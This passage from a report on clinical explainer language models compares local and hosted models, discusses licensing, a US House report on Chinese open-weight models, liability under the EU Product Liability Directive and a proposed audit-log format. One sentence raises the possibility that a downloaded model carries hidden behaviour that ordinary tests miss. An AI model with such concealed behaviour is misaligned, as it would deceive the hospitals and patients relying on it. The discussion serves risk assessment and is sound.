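Newer comparisons favour hosted models but also show large differences between local ones. In *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, Lanter, Masel and colleagues (2026) gave four models 20 invented questions of the kind orthopaedic patients might ask. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two surgical residents rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

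| Model | Where it ran | Average score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | hosted | 0.949 |
| GPT-5 | hosted | 0.937 |
| gpt-oss-120B | local | 0.873 |
| Apertus 70B | local | 0.693 |

The gap between the two local models is more than twice that between gpt-oss and Claude. Reviewers found harmful content in nine of Apertus's 20 answers and invented content in 11, but almost none of either in gpt-oss's answers. The significance tests treat four ratings of the same answer as separate observations, so they overstate the certainty. The models also had to give medical advice, which depends more on their own knowledge than reporting attributions does. Lanter and colleagues still consider local control an advantage and expect that a small model fine-tuned for orthopaedics could beat a general commercial one, but they did not test this.

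Weng and colleagues tested small specialised models on recognising ruled-out findings in radiology reports, such as "no evidence of dissection". They measured F1, which accounts for both missed findings and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 0.957. Three much smaller models, trained on 4,200 reports that a radiologist had labelled, scored between 0.982 and 0.985. The small models did slightly worse when language models supplied the labels instead, and the choice of language model made little difference.

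These small models classify words and can't write narratives, but a hospital might train one to check them, for example to tell "receiving dobutamine" from "not receiving dobutamine". Such a checker would run on modest hardware and stay the same when the explainer model changed. Weng and colleagues trained their small models on a computer rented for 63 cents an hour.

### The case against a local model

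Running the model locally moves the provider's work to the hospital. Staff have to install security updates, monitor the server, keep spare hardware and respond when the server fails at night. A small hospital may do this less reliably than a large provider. A server that holds prompts containing patient data is also a target for attackers, and keeping the data on site protects it only if the hospital's network is secure. A fixed model also keeps its faults, so an explainer model that misreads missing values will go on doing so until somebody replaces it.

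The licence can also limit the choice of model. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for instance, does not grant companies based in the EU the right to use them directly.

A model's country of origin may also matter. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs call this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later could take years. They recommend banning the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

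This is a political document, not a technical audit of any particular model, and its recommendations are not law. It still matters to hospitals because *NEURON* used a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and several other explainer studies used Qwen or DeepSeek. A downloaded model on a server without internet access can't send patient records to its developer. It could in principle contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but so could a model from any other country. A hospital with federal contracts might reasonably avoid Chinese models, even ones that pass all its tests, because they could be banned later.

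The choice between a local and a hosted model depends on the hospital. A hospital with capable technical staff, sensitive free-text prompts and a narrow explanation task has good reasons to run a model locally. If it lacks such staff, it may be safer with a hosted model, short prompts without identifiers and a replacement model that has already been tested.

### When the prediction is right and the narrative is wrong

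Suppose the ward tool correctly estimates the patient's risk at 35%, but the narrative wrongly gives low blood pressure as the main reason. A doctor gives fluids, which harm the patient because their kidneys can't remove them. The predictive model's accuracy statistics will never show this error, because its risk estimate was correct.

Several parties could share the responsibility. The doctor still has to examine the patient and use independent judgement. The hospital may be at fault if it installed the explainer model without testing it, and the manufacturer if it sold the tool without adequate checks. The model's provider is less directly involved, and OpenAI's guidance on patient data makes customers responsible for evaluating their own use of its services. How a court would divide the blame depends on the country and the contracts, and there is little case law about generated explanations.

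The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against manufacturers easier. It explicitly includes software and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it does not. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back into use can count as its manufacturer. A hospital that replaces the explainer model in a purchased tool without the vendor's agreement could therefore take on the vendor's liability.

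All of these parties need to know what the doctor read and where the error arose. Running the prompt again is a poor substitute for a record, because the model may have been retired or may write something different the next time. The provider's logs won't help either if it deletes them after 30 days, and under a zero-retention agreement there may be none. The better the privacy terms, the more the hospital depends on its own records. For the ward patient, a record might contain:

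```
TIME                 5 December 2026, 08:14
PATIENT              internal reference
PREDICTIVE MODEL     version and checksum of the file
INPUTS               creatinine 2.1, age 78, systolic 94, oxygen 97
RESULT               risk 0.35, baseline 0.20
ATTRIBUTIONS         +0.09, +0.07, +0.03, -0.04; method and version
EXPLAINER REQUESTED  model name, snapshot, host
EXPLAINER REPORTED   model name and fingerprint returned by the host
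SETTINGS             temperature, seed, reasoning level
PROMPT               complete text, including system prompt
ANSWER               complete text before any correction
CHECKS               version of the checker, result
DISPLAYED            final text, who opened it and when
```

With this record, an investigator can trace the error step by step. If blood pressure has the smallest effect in the attributions but appears in the answer as the main reason, the error came from the explainer model. If the answer matches the attributions, the investigator can check them against the predictive model, and then the inputs against the laboratory's original results. If the answer is right but the displayed text is wrong, the error is in the software between the explainer model and the display.

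Researchers rarely keep such complete records. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of radiology studies that used language models. Only 21.5% of the studies gave the model version and access date, 43.0% gave the full prompts and 17.2% gave the settings that control randomness. *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training* (Silacci, Giachetti and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies, of which seven provided prompts and most relied on closed models. A hospital that kept records this incomplete could not reconstruct a disputed explanation.

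Storing the narratives costs little, since 100,000 records of 10 KB each take up 1 GB. The records contain health data, so they need the same access controls as the rest of the patient's file. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a patient may complain years later, so it is more sensible to keep the records as long as the medical record. Keeping them that long also lets the hospital search for other patients who received the same kind of false explanation and correct their records before anyone acts on it.
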